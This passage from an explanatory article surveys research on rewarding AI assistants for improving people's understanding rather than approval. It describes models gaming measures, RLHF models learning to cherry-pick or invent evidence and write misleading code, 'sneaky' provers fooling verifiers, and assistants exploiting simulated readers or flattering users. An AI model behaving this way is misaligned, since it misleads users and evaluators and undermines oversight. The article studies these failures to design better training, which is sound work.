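| Forethought's guidance on advice | No | Raters | Minutes, or months for hindsight | Add "I'll flag this separately" to every reply | Proposed |
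| Access to evidence | Whether each source supports the claim | Yes, doing realistic work | Hours | Add real citations that take too long to check | Proposed |
| Arguing equally well for either side | No | Raters from both sides | Hours | Weaken the better case until the two match | Proposed |
| Volunteering contrary evidence | A complete set of evidence | Few or none | Minutes | Mention every opposing study but belittle it | Proposed |
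| Later endorsement | A record of what was left out | Yes | Weeks or months | Charm users so that they remember it kindly | Proposed |

DeliberationBench avoids the need for a known truth in another way, by using opinion changes in citizens' deliberations as its standard.

An assistant that games one of these measures will often do badly on another. If it mentions every opposing study but belittles them all, it can still get full marks for mentioning them, but people who hold the opposing view won't accept its account of their case. Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't train for a fixed set. Folders of studies and flip tests are easy to change, and a developer could run them on every new model. Tests of later endorsement take at least a month, so a company that releases models every few weeks would often get the results after the next model was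 out.

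## Training models to improve understanding instead of agreement

A measure of how well an assistant informs people can also be used as a training reward. Ordinary RLHF rewards approval, which depends on both whether an answer is right and how convincing it is.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and can write in two styles. When it writes plainly, raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When it writes in a more polished style, they approve 90% and 70%. The share of all answers they approve is

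plain: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

polished: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

Training on approval therefore favours the polished style. The model is still wrong 30% of the time, but raters now miss more than twice as many of its mistakes.

### The evidence that RLHF makes mistakes more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second, another model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two simplest of its tests. The researchers chose this reward because people who checked code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

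The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. After RLHF, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers on the reading task, up from 41.0%. On the coding task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had barely become more accurate. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the coding model wrote less readable programs with faults that the evaluators' tests missed.

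In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll traced much of this to bugs. The training code cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of examples did not include enough text to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

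They then corrected one version of the experiment by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer Llama model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or some other detail must have contributed to that pattern.

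The correction covers only part of the original work. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with a general reward model, trained on public ratings of chatbots. They did not rerun it with the reward model built for the task, which had produced the rise of 24.1 points and had also worked without the story. Nor did they rerun the coding task or repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the story was deliberate, since human judges in an earlier debate experiment had not read it either. However, those judges were given verified quotations.

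All three accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. The evaluators in the original study had little time but could consult the story, so the model did fool people who had the means to catch it. However, its training gave it almost no way to earn a reward by being right. The study is therefore better evidence of what approval training does on questions nobody can check than of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

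### Scoring a reader's forecast

Instead of asking whether people like an answer, a developer can score what they believe after reading it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text allows readers to make calibrated forecasts. If readers of such a model come away 70% sure of various claims, about 70% of those claims should be true. They trained a model towards this in five steps:

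1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The original model writes many paragraphs in response. A second model summarises them and converts the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives the first a confidence of about 90%.
3. The researchers train the original model to write summaries of this kind directly, so that it can express doubt.
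4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a new paragraph. A reader, played by other models, sees the paragraph and the trivia question, lists the possible answers and gives each a probability.
5. The model receives a reward based on the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

The main part of the reward is

reward = log(probability given to the true answer)

using the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the reader is certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Two smaller terms keep the reader's probabilities adding up to one and stop the model from drifting too far from how it wrote after step 3.

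Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 60% of the time. One passage leaves the reader 60% confident in such a claim, and another leaves the reader 90% confident. Their average rewards are

reader at 60%: 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.67

reader at 90%: 0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.98

The second passage scores better when the claim is true (−0.11 compared with −0.51) but much worse when it is false (−2.30 compared with −0.92). A reward for belief change would reverse the ranking and favor the second passage, because it moved a reader who started at 50% by 40 points, while the first moved them by 10. The British persuasion researchers used this kind of reward to select replies, and it made their models' claims slightly less accurate.

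The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so if nobody can tell the true claims from the false ones, the average reward is highest when readers give each claim a 60% chance of being true. A model that can tell them apart earns more by sharing that information. Suppose half of the claims belong to a group that is true 90% of the time and the rest to a group that is true 30% of the time. Readers who learn each claim's group will score about −0.47 on average, compared with about −0.67 for readers who assign 60% to every claim. A model therefore can't earn the highest reward by hedging everything.

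The same reward discourages selective disclosure. In the example of the ten studies on white roof paint, the full evidence supported 80% confidence, while the six favourable studies alone left the user 98.5% confident. If such claims are true 80% of the time, the full account receives an average reward of −0.50 and the selective one −0.85. Cherry-picking lowers the reward through its effect on the user's forecast, so the developer doesn't have to define it or detect it in the text.

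Band and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared the resulting model with the same model trained to give correct answers. Readers of the calibrated model made significantly better calibrated forecasts, with about the same or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the model had not trained on. The calibrated model's readers were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4, although GPT-4 contains far more factual knowledge.

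The trained model could also write biographies, which were not part of its training. The comparison model wrote a confident career history of the racing car designer Rory Byrne that got several details wrong. The calibrated model assigned 75% confidence to the claim that Byrne had worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It also wrote that it was uncertain whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so this expression of doubt helps a reader much less than one that included the right answer.

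The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. That is a sensible way to test a text, but it meant that readers relied on the model to make their forecasts, and the experiment did not test whether they understood why an answer was right.

More recent work has trained models by scoring their own forecasts instead of a reader's. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards, all of which in theory encourage a model to state its true probability. The logarithmic rule produced the best calibration, while the squared-gap rule, known as the Brier score, produced the model that was best at separating events that happened from those that did not.

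In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) report that adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration. They also warn that scoring a forecast against a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. Such reasoning would be a worse fault in an assistant than in a forecasting tool, because an assistant's users may read the reasoning to learn something.

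### Asking for the rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ratings as the reward but changes when people give them. Suppose a shopper who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot which of three sets has that resolution, and none of them does. A chatbot that says one does may get a good rating at the end of the conversation, but it would get a bad one after the television arrived.

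During training, a language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy. A simulation then shows the model what happens next, such as whether the product meets the shopper's needs, before the model says which of two conversations was better. The simulation bases the result on facts about the products, not the chatbot's description of them, so the chatbot gains nothing by describing them falsely.

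The researchers also scored how well each purchase served the shopper. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. In simulated shopping, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while this score fell below zero.

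Both kinds of chatbot were then tested on 200 people. Each person received a shopping task and asked about products whose features they could not see.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
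| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading customers. Training on delayed ratings also improved results on hallucination tests and slightly improved them on sycophancy tests, although the training covered only shopping.

These were assigned tasks with prewritten answers, and the outcome was easy to check. Anyone can find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone an assistant has persuaded of a false claim about immigration may never see it corrected. Delayed ratings also don't require understanding, since a shopper who trusts a truthful chatbot can buy the right television without knowing what 8K means.

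### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make correct answers easier to check. They first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for reaching the right answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

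The team then trained two models against each other in repeated rounds. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, is randomly assigned a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on these new solutions and learns to catch the latest kinds of misleading ones.

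Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers, a loss the team calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

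People also found it harder to spot the errors in later sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have had design flaws. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

In another variant, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In many rounds, the prover eventually got fewer than a fifth of its answers right while its solutions grew more convincing. This shows more directly than the disputed reading experiment that rewarding approval can reward errors, though here the approval came from a small model. Larger verifiers that had trained on earlier attacks could resist new ones for the length of the experiment.

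Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were correct on 56.9% of 1,024 test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A version of the older method scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that its score may have been lower because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

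The paper did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to preserve the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a user would still need to be able to find the error.

Both methods need training problems with known answers. They can also succeed without teaching the user much, because a person can confirm every line of a solution and still not know how to start the next problem.

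### Rewarding what a simulated student learns

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) come closer to rewarding understanding. They trained tutors to help a simulated student with mathematics. The student is an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so its mistakes are real rather than role-played.

An earlier system had tested the student on the same problem while the tutor's words were still visible. The easiest way for the tutor to raise the score was to give the answer. Macina and colleagues instead test the student on a new problem that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. They also replace every message from the tutor with a placeholder, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. When the student improves, the learning gain is

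gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from solving such problems 25% of the time to 55% gains 0.30 of a possible 0.75, or 0.4.

A tutor trained on the learning gain alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated gain. Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's score, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the habit. The researchers therefore replaced the reward with a penalty whenever a judging model finds that the tutor stated something false or handed over the solution.

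With both conditions in place, the largest tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although it was not explicitly rewarded for this. It also stopped giving students work to do on their own. Good teachers assign such work as they gradually withdraw their help, but the benefit comes later, and each training episode ended after one problem.

An automatic scorer compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers. Training raised the smallest tutor's win rate from 30% to 78% and a much larger tutor's from 82% to 89%. No human students took part, and the simulated student remembers nothing after the test because all of its progress is in the text of the conversation. Hiding the tutor's words does not show whether the student worked out a line itself or copied it from the tutor.

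The other difficulty is simulating students who make the same mistakes as real ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained simulators on the records of individual chess players, learners of English and mathematics students. Their chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when asked to play the student. They then used a trained simulator to provide the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor as more accurate, more personalised and better at guiding students than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, the researchers did not measure whether players improved.

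Yang and colleagues also score how readily a simulator adopts a tutor's suggested correction. Their chess simulators scored 0.91 out of 1. The suggested correction is always right in these records, so the score doesn't measure whether the simulated student would resist bad advice. If an assistant is trained with simulated users who accept whatever they hear, it can earn the same reward for a false correction as for a true one, unless the developer checks the answers separately.

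Other developers still train assistants on approval from simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant trained to maximise the average rating that a simulated user gives its replies. This is cheaper than asking people, but it brings back the problem of rewarding convincing mistakes. KnowSim's knowledge-gain score could replace those ratings once it no longer rewards misleading explanations.

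### Rewarding persuasion only when the answer is right

Another idea is to train a model to be much better at defending correct conclusions than incorrect ones. The developer would use questions with provable answers, reward the model when raters approve a correct answer, and penalise it when they approve a wrong one. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, the two writing styles from the start of this section would earn

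plain: 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.47

polished: 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The plain style now scores higher. But if the model is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the plain style scores 0.69 and the polished one 0.74. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so the penalty for convincing mistakes lowers its score less. At 90% accuracy, the penalty would have to be more than 2.25 times the reward for the plain style to score higher again.

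Training a model this way might also make it less persuasive when it is wrong about questions without provable answers, such as those in moral philosophy, but this is conjecture. The model might learn to write plainly where someone can check its answers and persuasively everywhere else. It might also argue badly for falsehoods during training without losing the ability to argue well for them. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories is evidence that a model can be unwilling to defend falsehoods, but not that it is unable to. Because one model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover in the OpenAI experiment, it became better at both roles.

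A more basic obstacle is that a model can be sincerely wrong, and it would then defend its false view as well as it defends anything else. Basing the reward on debate would at least supply an opponent to look for the error, but if nobody can settle the question, the winner still depends on what the judge finds convincing.

### Accurate beliefs without understanding

The reward based on the reader's forecast comes closest of these to the aim of improving what people believe. But it only measures how accurate the reader's belief is, so a bare "I'm 90% sure" that the reader trusts gets the same reward as a clear explanation that leads to the same figure. Training might even favour the bare number, because an explanation gives the reader more chances to get confused.

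The reward can also favour unfair methods of persuasion. Suppose the evidence supports 80% confidence, but an honest account leaves a doubtful reader at 60%. If the assistant invents an expert's endorsement and the reader's confidence rises to 80%, the average reward improves from −0.59 to −0.50. A separate check for false statements would catch the invented endorsement but miss flattery that had the same effect.

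What helps people while they have an assistant may also differ from what helps them later. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then judged new images without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's well-calibrated probabilities, a second saw more cautious ones, and a third saw only its verdicts.

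The second group, which saw the cautious display, cut its calibration error by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Someone who copied the AI's probabilities would have made better forecasts with the well-calibrated display than with the cautious one, so a reward for the reader's immediate forecast could have selected a display that did not improve people's calibration. The cautious display gave no clear advantage in classifying the cells, at which all three groups improved by about three or four points. The second group seems mostly to have learned to be less certain in general, rather than which cells were hard to judge.

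To reward understanding, a developer would have to test people on something new when they could no longer see the assistant's text. The developer could do this by combining the forecasting reward with the hidden-tutor test. For instance, after reading why penicillin doesn't cure colds, the reader would forecast whether it kills bacteria that have no cell walls. Deferring to the assistant's original answer would not help. This combination is also conjecture, and it would require new questions that the assistant could not predict and coach people to answer.

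Training for understanding would also require readers, and if they are simulated, the model can learn to exploit their weaknesses. For example, some simulated listeners changed their views more after bare repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. Band and colleagues guarded against this by penalising large departures from the model's earlier writing and by testing the finished model on people. A developer who trained for longer would need to repeat the human test, since simulated readers who respond like people at first may stop doing so once the assistant has learned to exploit them.

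Experiments with people so far support only the narrower claims that training a model can help readers make better calibrated forecasts, reduce shoppers' regret and make solutions easier to check. None of these experiments tested whether people could explain what a trained model had told them or apply it to a changed case.

Questions of value are harder still because they have no agreed answer to score. A developer could reward an assistant for improving users' forecasts of how rent control would affect rents and construction, and let users decide how much each effect matters. Someone would still have to choose which effects to ask about. If the developer scored users' final opinions instead, the developer would have to decide which opinion was correct, and the training would teach the assistant to persuade users of it.

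The reward could instead depend on how well users can state the case for the side they reject, as judged by people on that side. Developers would not have to decide which opinion is correct, but the reward would again depend on approval. Supporters of rent control, for example, might prefer a flattering version of their case to an accurate one, and an assistant could learn to teach users the flattering version.
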